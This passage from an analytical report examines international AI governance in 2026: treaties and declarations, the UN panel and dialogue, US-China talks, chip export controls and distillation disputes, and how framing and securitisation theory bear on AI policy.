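Other ministers worried more about who would decide. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, wanted a global framework because a few countries and private companies held immense power over everyone else. Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, said that developing countries needed "capacity, access, and voice" and that AI must not become a tool of coercion or a technological monopoly. Panama's foreign minister called for an international regulatory framework and argued that private development could no longer escape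 public scrutiny. A year later, President Lula of Brazil, who spoke just before Trump, also asked for regulation of AI and large technology companies.

Countries that are behind in AI may want both access to the technology and a voice in governing it, and these demands can conflict. A government that wants access may oppose limits on AI because its country has barely begun to benefit from it. Limits would also require countries that had planned to catch up to give up more than those already ahead. If members of an agreement froze frontier training, American and Chinese companies would keep the best models, most of the chips and the engineers who know how to use them.

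India made a similar complaint about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it refused to join. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, called the treaty's different rules for nuclear and non-nuclear states "nuclear apartheid". Most countries without nuclear weapons joined anyway, partly because they did not want their neighbours to have them. An AI treaty would be easier for such countries to accept if they received computing power and training as soon as the limits began.

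Russia also objects to exclusion, though it has a permanent seat and a veto on the Security Council. Its delegate said that the West had too many seats on the council and criticised the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France for leaving out most developing countries. He also asked a fair question about who would decide which uses of AI are responsible. Russia preferred bodies open to all UN members and said the UN should coordinate work on AI.

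China supports a central role for the UN. Ma Zhaoxu, its executive vice foreign minister, told the council that AI must remain under human control and that rules should rest on broad consensus. He promised 200 training programmes for developing countries and promoted China's plan for a global AI cooperation organisation. He also condemned efforts to cut supply chains and stretch the meaning of national security, an obvious reference to American chip controls.

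China combines this with a strong view of sovereignty. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it asks companies to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws when supplying AI there, and it opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, social systems or social order. So China can support the UN while insisting that each government controls AI at home. Ma did not propose inspections of data centres or limits on training. China would give up little by joining a UN forum in which every country has a voice, but admitting inspectors to a Chinese laboratory would be a real concession.

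President Macron of France has a different answer to dependence. On the day Trump spoke, Macron asked countries to build an open-source frontier model independent of China and the United States, according to Ya Libnan's *Macron urges world to ‘stand firm’ against ‘abuse of power by empires’* (2026). Haqqin.az's *Макрон бросает вызов Трампу* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody should become a vassal of a great power. He wants European countries to pool money and computing power with Canada, India, Brazil, Singapore and states in Africa and the Gulf. On 3 December he was still urging Europe to invest faster to keep up, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026).

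A shared model would give its members access that no foreign government could switch off, and it might give them more influence in negotiations. But the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, and Macron's partners have only part of the rest. The plan would also add a competitor to the race, and in Armstrong and his co-authors' model of an AI race, extra competitors usually make a disaster more likely. If the new model reached the frontier and someone then found a dangerous ability in it, nobody could recall its published weights. A coalition could avoid some of these risks by sharing a slightly older model, which would still be enough for most schools, clinics and government offices.

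### Limiting what an authority could do

Governments can reduce the danger of tyranny by giving an international body few powers. A narrow mandate might let it count chips, inspect large training runs and collect incident reports, while forbidding it to regulate what people say with AI or to train frontier models itself. Other bodies could punish violations, and a court could hear complaints from countries or companies that thought the inspectors had exceeded their authority.

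Narrow mandates sometimes grow. The European Coal and Steel Community began in 1952 with authority over two industries in six countries, and its institutions developed into those of the European Union. Supporters of sovereignty could take this as a warning, but the major extensions came through treaties that each member had to ratify, and Britain was able to leave in 2020.

Shared vetoes prevent any one country from using the authority against the rest, but they also make it less effective. Suppose each country with a veto would approve an abusive order 20% of the time and a justified one 90% of the time, independently of the others:

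| Countries with a veto | Chance that an abusive order passes | Chance that a justified order passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% |
| 2 | 4% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 59% |

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China each have a veto, which protects them from each other but does not protect Brazil or Nigeria from an order that both veto holders support. The Montreal Protocol has a better rule. If members cannot reach consensus on changing its limits, two-thirds of those voting must agree, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An AI treaty could use a similar rule for new limits, though inspectors would need to be able to visit a suspicious site without waiting for a vote.

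Expiry dates require an authority's supporters to justify it again at each renewal. If an agreement lasted five years and members had a 90% chance of renewing it each time, it would have a 59% chance of lasting 30 years. That would reassure people who fear permanent control but alarm those who think safety research will take decades. But governments can renew powers out of habit. The US Congress set several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire after four years, but kept extending some of them until 2020.

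A panel of experts could decide when to lift the limits, which might stop governments from renewing them carelessly or ending them too early. Finke warns that governments might see this as a further loss of sovereignty, because the experts could be more or less cautious than they are. Members could instead keep the decision for themselves and ask the panel to publish its advice. A government that ignored the advice would then have to explain why to its voters.

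## What have governments agreed, and what divides the United States and China?

By early December 2026, governments had produced a treaty on AI and many declarations, but no agreement that legally limits how capable companies can make their models. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, had promised each other talks and a channel for reporting incidents.

### The first treaty and the summit pledges

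The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that ratify it are legally bound to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. These duties apply fully to public authorities, but each government chooses how to deal with private companies. The convention excludes national defence and most research and development before release, and it does not require governments to limit the size of the models that companies train. The European Union, the United Kingdom and, under President Biden, the United States signed it. China took no part in the negotiations.

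The AI summits that began in 2023 produced only non-binding commitments:

| Document | Who endorsed it | Main content | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and governments should study the risks together | Russia |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI | Companies set limits on risk and do not develop or deploy a model they cannot keep within them | DeepSeek and Alibaba |
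| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 governments, including China | AI should be open, inclusive and sustainable | The United States and the United Kingdom |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Dozens of governments, including the United States and China | Wider access to AI and voluntary cooperation | Neither of the two leading AI powers |

The Seoul commitments are the most demanding, since a company that kept them would have to stop work on a model it could not make safe. But each company writes its own limits, and nobody can penalise it for exceeding them. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that the United States and China later signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies at a G20 ministers' meeting in Chapel Hill, shortly before their own AI talks in September 2026.

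### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report. They may describe the evidence but not prescribe policy, and they may not cover military AI. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The panel nevertheless includes two Americans, along with two Chinese experts.

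The UN dialogue on AI governance first met in Geneva in July 2026. Every UN member could take part, which gave many countries without frontier developers their first regular forum on the subject. But the General Assembly had asked only for a co-chairs' summary, so governments had no agreement to sign. The next session is due in New York in 2027.

### Three proposals in one September week

Twenty-two leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission put their names to the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. Its text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published, makes three requests:

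1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory tests before release, and independent evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

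The Call's text is weaker than Garekar's description of it as a call for binding international oversight. The word "mandatory" applies only to the companies' tests, and states need only "explore" an institution. The Call is not binding, names no capability thresholds and sets no date.

Nine of the 22 signatories came from outside Europe, including the leaders of Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan. The list on 21 September did not include the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. The signatories therefore had authority over few of the companies they addressed, though the European Commission can enforce the EU's AI Act against those that sell in the EU.

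Two days later the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI, where Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke. The Council is the one UN body that can impose binding duties on every member state, but this meeting was a briefing, at which members hear speakers and state their views. Either the United States or China could veto a binding resolution, and Trump had rejected global control of AI in his General Assembly speech the day before the meeting.

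On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the idea of a framework convention. He told the General Assembly that it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for frontier model companies. He asked for rigorous tests before deployment and clear limits on what autonomous systems can do. He also suggested an institution to set technical standards, as existing agencies do for telecommunications and nuclear technology. Garekar reports that President Erdoğan of Türkiye made a similar request for a common legal framework. A convention could bind its members, but Balakrishnan presented it as one option to explore, and there was no draft.

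### The Paris Declaration

The most detailed of the 2026 texts, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), came from a meeting in Paris on 9 November. Nine governments signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. So did nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The signatories made commitments in three areas.

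They will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, which should make tests in different countries easier to compare. The framework covers both misuse and loss of control.

Developers agree to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to keep a means of shutting models down "including during training and internal use". Many national laws are unclear about training and internal use or do not cover them. The shutdown promise applies only to operations within a developer's control, so it does not help once someone has downloaded a model's weights. Developers also agree to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable discretion.

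Governments and companies will share information about serious incidents and early warning signs. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

The declaration does not make these promises legally enforceable, and it includes no deadlines, inspections or penalties. The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this has little effect in a country with no such standards.

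Five of the nine governments had already joined the September Call. France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom were new, so 24 countries had endorsed at least one of the two texts. The United States and China had endorsed neither. No Chinese developer signed in Paris, and neither did Google, Meta or SpaceX, although Hassabis of Google and Musk of SpaceX had backed Amodei in September.

The Paris text is more specific than the Call about testing and incidents, but more cautious about institutions. In September the signatories wanted to explore a body that could enable verification. In Paris they agreed to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation on incidents "would help, and what its scope could be". The added caution may have been necessary to get companies and more governments to sign, or it may simply have resulted from different people being involved.

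### From Beijing to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as preparatory and says it produced no major agreement or concrete cooperation. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, points out that the two leading AI powers went more than two years after Geneva without another round of formal talks.

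Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese spokesman confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials discussed AI again during trade negotiations in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, focused on setting up a channel for incidents.

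Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists eight results of the visit, which ran from 23 to 25 September. The seventh is that the two governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The two armed forces would also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

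None of this limits what either country may develop. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. For example, the published wording does not make clear whether the US government would have had to report OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face to Beijing, or how soon.

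The summit "produced no major breakthroughs", according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The article quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts could make relations more durable than personal diplomacy between the leaders could.

### The Shenzhen meeting

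On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Three days later, Trump and Xi met for about an hour at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. It was their third meeting of the year, and they also had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the US and Chinese leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This is weak evidence of a new agreement, because the phrase does not appear in the Chinese account of the meeting and neither government had published a list of guardrails.

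The most specific account came from Bessent on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first rule is broader. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break it, but probably not the second rule, because one attack is hardly a major operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

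The Chinese account, which Xinhua published in Chinese on the day of the meeting, does not mention military AI. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. It lists AI among several areas for cooperation and says the two sides will draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

### Comparing the official statements

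The September statements are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records his order of 29 September replacing the older term. The Super Intelligence Dialogue is therefore about AI in general, not only systems that far exceed human abilities. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two September texts together, and Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) adds comments by China's foreign minister, Wang Yi.

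| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | The two countries "established" an SI Dialogue | They "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | "AI", except when reporting Trump's words in Shenzhen |
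| Misuse | Not in the passage on the dialogue | Wang says the leaders agreed to prevent it jointly |
| Military AI, after Shenzhen | Humans must be involved | Not mentioned |
| Rules | Trump warns that regulation could hamper innovation | Wang wants talks on rules that apply worldwide |

The difference over military AI matters most. In 2024 both governments published the promise about nuclear weapons, so either could later hold the other to it. The evidence for the broader promise of November 2026 is an American official's statement. China may well accept that promise, since Xi's statement about human control is compatible with it, but Xinhua's account does not include it.

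Wang said in October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump rejected global AI regulation in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China gives up little by proposing to discuss global rules while the United States rejects them, and its position would be easier to judge if Washington made an offer.

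It is also unclear what became of the dialogue planned for November. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) suggests that the dialogue was the Shenzhen meeting. If so, it was part of a one-hour meeting that also covered tariffs and the Strait of Hormuz. Xinhua's account of Shenzhen does not mention the dialogue by name. The two leaders expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

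### The leader's fear and the follower's fear

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap in computing power is much wider, at about seven to one by Epoch AI's estimate and five to one by the UN panel's. The American lead in models is fairly short despite this large advantage in chips, partly because companies also use their chips to serve customers and partly because methods spread quickly.

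These gaps make a limit hard to negotiate, because almost any rule favours one side. Suppose that the American lead is seven months and that both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed:

| Limit | What happens to the lead | Who would probably object |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop where they are | It lasts as long as the agreement | China |
| Both may advance to the present American frontier | It disappears after seven months | The United States |
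| Both advance at half speed | The gap in ability stays the same, but takes 14 months to cross | Possibly neither |
| Neither may add AI chips | The American advantage in computing power becomes permanent | China |

A shared limit on the speed of AI progress looks like the fairest compromise, and it is close to what Amodei has proposed for American companies. But it is the hardest to check, because inspectors can count chips or record the size of a training run but have no agreed way to measure how fast a country's AI is improving.

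American officials treat their country's lead over China in AI as protection. Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. On that view, a common ceiling would weaken the United States' protection even if China kept every promise. The argument is weaker for the risk of losing control of an AI system, because a lead helps a company control its own system only if the company spends the extra time on safety.

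The Chinese fear comes from older history. In an interview on 25 September, Balakrishnan said that China had missed the industrial revolution and then suffered more than a century of humiliation and unequal treaties. He thought it did not intend to miss out again. This is a Singaporean's interpretation, but it would explain why a proposal to stop everyone at today's level could look to Beijing like another unequal treaty.

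Each side also has reason to think the other is bargaining from weakness. Trump says the United States is well ahead. Asia Times (2026) found Chinese state media and commentators arguing that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. A government that expects to be stronger next year has little reason to accept a limit this year, so if both governments expect that, both will wait.

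### Chips and copied models

Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep China from buying the most advanced AI chips, though it has changed the limit several times. According to AsiaOne, the best chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence in November 2026 was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product. Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own supply. The new restrictions also apply to data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power.

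The controls protect the lead that Amodei wants to use for work on safety. But before the September summit, Chinese commentators expected tighter controls whatever happened, and thought these would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If China's government also expects tighter controls with or without an agreement, it would gain little by signing one.

Verification would also be harder if China made its own advanced chips in large numbers, because inspectors could no longer rely on a few foreign suppliers and would need access to Chinese factories. Computing power rented from abroad is easier to monitor than a domestic data centre because the foreign owner has records of who used it. The November rules block such rentals, which may widen the lead but also reduce the information available about Chinese training.

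The United States might instead use the chips as part of a bargain, licensing more of them for declared data centres in China if inspectors could check how the owners used them. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered civilian technology in return for inspections. But withdrawing a licence would not bring back chips already delivered, so the United States would want a way to disable them remotely, and China would not want American chips that Washington could switch off.

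Distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) is another source of mistrust. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a memo in which Kratsios accused Chinese entities of distillation on an "industrial scale". The Next Web reported that in September three US security agencies made the same accusation against six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

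Developers everywhere use distillation, and it is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competing products. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. Reuters also quoted an unnamed American official who considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

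This disagreement affects how long American companies could safely slow down. If Chinese progress depends mainly on copying, it should slow when American progress does, because Chinese developers will have fewer new abilities to copy. They could catch up but would struggle to get far ahead. If they depend mainly on their own research, a pause in the United States would let them pull ahead. Officials who say distillation explains most of China's progress therefore have less reason to fear a pause than their argument about the race suggests. They still have reason to object to the copying. Companies that fear it will also be reluctant to give foreign evaluators close access to their models.

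### First steps or a substitute?

These agreements could be read optimistically as a first step toward something stricter. Scher and colleagues' route to a binding treaty starts with small promises, followed by secure channels between senior officials. The September agreement contains part of this. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow in purpose and useful to both sides.

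The Cold War offers some evidence that rivals can move from a communication line to legal duties while continuing to compete. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. In 1971 each accepted a binding duty to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The hotline did not cause these agreements, and negotiations on a test ban had already begun in 1958.

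On a sceptical reading, talks let both governments appear responsible while avoiding limits. They held a dialogue in 2024, produced little, and let it lapse. Communication between them has also failed when relations were worst. China cancelled the 2022 maritime safety talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Trump administration rejects international control of AI in principle, so it may regard the dialogue as an alternative to a treaty rather than preparation for one.

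The multilateral texts can be read in the same two ways. Common tests and incident reports would make a later treaty easier to write, and countries could turn parts of the Paris Declaration into national law. The texts could also let companies and governments say they had dealt with the problem, even though the leading American and Chinese authorities were absent.

The question would be easier to settle if the United States and China published an agreement, similar to the one from 1971, requiring them to report certain AI incidents to each other within a fixed time. More meetings would not settle it, because they are likely under both readings. The agreement would have to cover incidents at each country's own companies, since a duty to report only attacks by criminals would require no concession from either government.

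Some illustrative numbers show why this would be more informative. Suppose someone thinks the two readings equally likely, and makes these guesses about the next 12 months:

| Event | Chance if these are first steps | Chance if they are a substitute | Belief in "first steps" after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another round of talks | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| A published duty to report incidents | 40% | 5% | 89% |

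The last column divides the chance under the hopeful reading by the sum of the two chances. Another round of talks barely changes the starting belief of 50% in the hopeful reading, while a published duty to report raises it to 89%. If no such duty appears within the year, the belief falls only to about 39%, since even sincere negotiators might need longer. The Soviet Union and the United States took eight years to get from their hotline to the agreement on accidents, and a similar delay for AI would last until 2034.

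## How do leaders and campaigners describe the risk, and to what effect?

Leaders who disagree about international control of AI often also disagree about what kind of problem AI is. One may describe it as a prize that a rival could win, and another as a hazard that could hurt everyone. These descriptions affect which policies seem sensible and which seem absurd.

A frame describes an issue in a way that makes some causes, dangers and remedies stand out over others. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, lists four parts: a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. In speeches about risk, these usually appear as a danger, a victim, a culprit and a remedy. In Entman's example, American journalists covering the Cold War treated civil wars abroad as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as aggressors and presented American support for the other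 side as the solution.

On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, warned that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity" (The New Indian Express, *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*, 2026). He also said that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI, and called for international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026).

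Speakers can also describe the risk without saying who is responsible for it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The absence of a culprit may help to explain why the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were willing to sign it.

Wording can change people's choices even when the facts stay the same. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would certainly save 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people (72%) chose the certain option. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same option as one in which 400 people would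 die, only 22% chose it.

Framing can also keep options out of a debate. Entman writes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders argued about whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time, and negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait hardly came up. A debate about how to win an AI race can leave out a joint slowdown in the same way.

### Five descriptions of the same technology

| Frame | Danger | Victim | Culprit | Natural remedy |
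|---|---|---|---|---|
| A danger to all humanity | Loss of control or catastrophic misuse | Everyone | Reckless developers, or nobody in particular | Limits that apply in every country |
| A race between nations | A rival gets ahead | The nation | The rival, and regulators at home | Faster development and export controls |
| Foreign control of a national asset | Outsiders restrict the nation's technology | Its companies and voters | International officials | Staying out of treaties |
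| Harm to children, jobs and communities | Unsafe products, lost work, unwanted data centres | Families, workers and towns | Technology companies | Domestic consumer, labour and planning law |
| Unequal access | Exclusion from AI and from decisions about it | Poorer countries | Rich countries and their companies | Shared computing power, training and a seat at the table |

The Center for AI Safety's phrase "global priority" suggests a need for international action, because if everyone is in danger, a rule that exempts one country leaves the danger in place. However, a government could accept the phrase and offer only joint research.

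Senator Ted Cruz described AI development as a race in 2025 when he announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him as saying that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". If AI development is a race, any rule that slows American developers helps China, so supporters of a safety rule have to show that it won't slow them or that China will follow it too.

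On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN that he rejected any "globalist scheme", describing AI as something American that outsiders wanted to control. He added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). People often combine this framing with talk of a race against China, but the two can lead to different policies. A senator who mainly wants to beat China might accept a treaty that held China back more than the United States, but one who objects to foreign control would reject it.

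Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, described a domestic danger at the end of June 2025, when Congress was considering a measure to stop states from regulating AI. She said the measure could "allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Someone who sees the problem this way can go to a state legislature, a court or a planning board. A treaty adds little when the company, the product and the injured child are all in the same country. However, anger about such harms could help to pass the national laws that any AI treaty would depend on.

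*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) notes that in 2024 the African Union asked for global AI governance to "reflect the perspectives of the Global South", meaning the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Such calls seek an international remedy, but one that usually involves more AI in more places. Diplomats who fear that AI could cause human extinction and those who fear their countries will be left out could both vote to create a UN body for AI, then disagree about whether it should restrict the technology or spread it.

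### Turning a risk into a security threat

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book. According to *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), someone in authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, usually a nation, and asks an audience to accept measures outside ordinary politics. The attempt succeeds if the audience agrees, whether or not the threat is real. For example, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but would probably have refused some of the Act's surveillance powers a year earlier.

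Many AI rules could be adopted without such an emergency. Aviation and drug companies already report safety information to regulators, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a government could ask the same of AI developers through normal politics. They think a system that registered and controlled every AI above a certain level of ability would probably require securitisation first. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, with its research bans and possible air strikes, clearly belongs in that category.

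Buzan and Waever (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, extended securitisation theory to threats above the level of the state, such as threats to a whole civilisation or to humanity. They call this macrosecuritisation. Appeals on behalf of humanity tend to struggle, they explain, because it is hard to find an audience for a threat to the whole world. States can easily present each other as threats, and a president who does so has citizens ready to listen. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that a clear opponent strengthens a group's sense of identity. Humanity has no human opponent, and an AI that does not exist yet does not fill that role well.

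The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why states so often fail to act against threats to everyone. *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, a memorial page, reproduces the summary of his dissertation, which covers the failure to control atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. Sears concluded that the great powers decide the outcome, because no world authority can act for humanity. They may reach agreement if they mainly want to protect humanity, but if they mainly want to protect themselves, their fear of each other outweighs their fear of the common threat. He thought the result depended on how stable the balance of power is, how much influence competing groups have within each country, and what the leaders believe.

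None of these conditions looks promising for AI in late 2026. Washington and Beijing each have some reason to think the balance is moving their way. American companies are divided. Amodei and Altman want a slowdown, but Mark Zuckerberg distanced Meta from the idea, according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026), and Roytburg reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the fears overblown. Trump thinks the existential threat is a hoax. Sears's theory therefore predicts no strong agreement, and governments have not reached one. This supports the theory only modestly, because AI was one of the cases he used to build it.

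An appeal to humanity could also be effective but harmful. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells repeat Wæver's warning that states may use security language to expand their own power without good reason. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) similarly ask whether Sears's proposal to make human survival the aim of security policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power.

### How a national threat displaces a global one

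Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tested the theory on 25 American texts about AI from government bodies, technical experts and the press. They labelled passages by theme and counted how often two themes occurred together. Four of their counts show how closely writers connect a danger with a remedy:

| Theme of the passage | Together with regulation | Together with militarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 19 | 0 |
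| An adversary | 1 | 18 |

Two official documents differ in the same way. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, regulation accounted for 20% of the labels and militarisation for under 2%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, regulation accounted for 3% and militarisation for 11%. The report mentioned China 696 times.

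This difference may arise because a security commission will write about security whoever is president, or because the commission's report dates from Trump's first term and the order from Biden's. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider both explanations but have too few texts to choose between them. Their counts also show only what the writers mentioned together and don't measure whether readers agreed. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) gives another reason for caution, finding that the United States, the European Union and China describe AI threats in similar language but govern AI differently, which it attributes to differences between their institutions.

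In at least one clear case, the fear of losing a race to China has displaced the fear of losing control of AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. People who fear that China will get there first see such a programme as the obvious response, while those who fear loss of control think it would increase the danger.

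But national security arguments can also make the rest of the world safer. A government that fears an AI-assisted biological attack on its own cities might force developers to add safeguards that would also protect foreigners. A rule that made American companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies would also keep the weights from criminals. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 partly to stop its enemies from acquiring similar ones, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature less than three years later.

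Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that what a leader fears matters more than whom the leader wants to protect. A president who fears that AI agents could shut down American power stations has a reason to talk to Beijing, because the same agents could shut down Chinese ones. If the president fears Beijing instead, that is a reason to build the agents first.

### Does talk of a race create one?

In a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of a race from the dangers of talking about one. In a real race, developers may cut corners on safety and governments may come into conflict. Talk of a race alone can make countries feel insecure and discourage them from cooperating or thinking carefully about what they are building. They suggested describing AI as a shared project for the common good.

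The assurance game, in which each side slows down only if it thinks the other will probably do the same, shows how words could have this effect. Suppose American speeches about victory lower the Chinese government's estimate of the chance that the United States will slow down from 60% to 40%. China's best choice is then to race rather than slow down, although the technology and the payoffs haven't changed. American officials see the new Chinese spending and take it as proof that they were right.

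*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that talk of a race could help cause one. It argues that China is not obviously acting, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, but may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the US–China race for global dominance largely a fiction. The critic argues that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West, that many of the people promoting it stand to gain from investment or weaker regulation, and that the real race is between companies, most of them American. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* likewise accuses officials and AI companies of using national security language strategically, which keeps domestic rules weak and reduces international initiatives to statements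 of principle. But it finds that people in China, as well as in the United States, use the arms-race argument against regulation.

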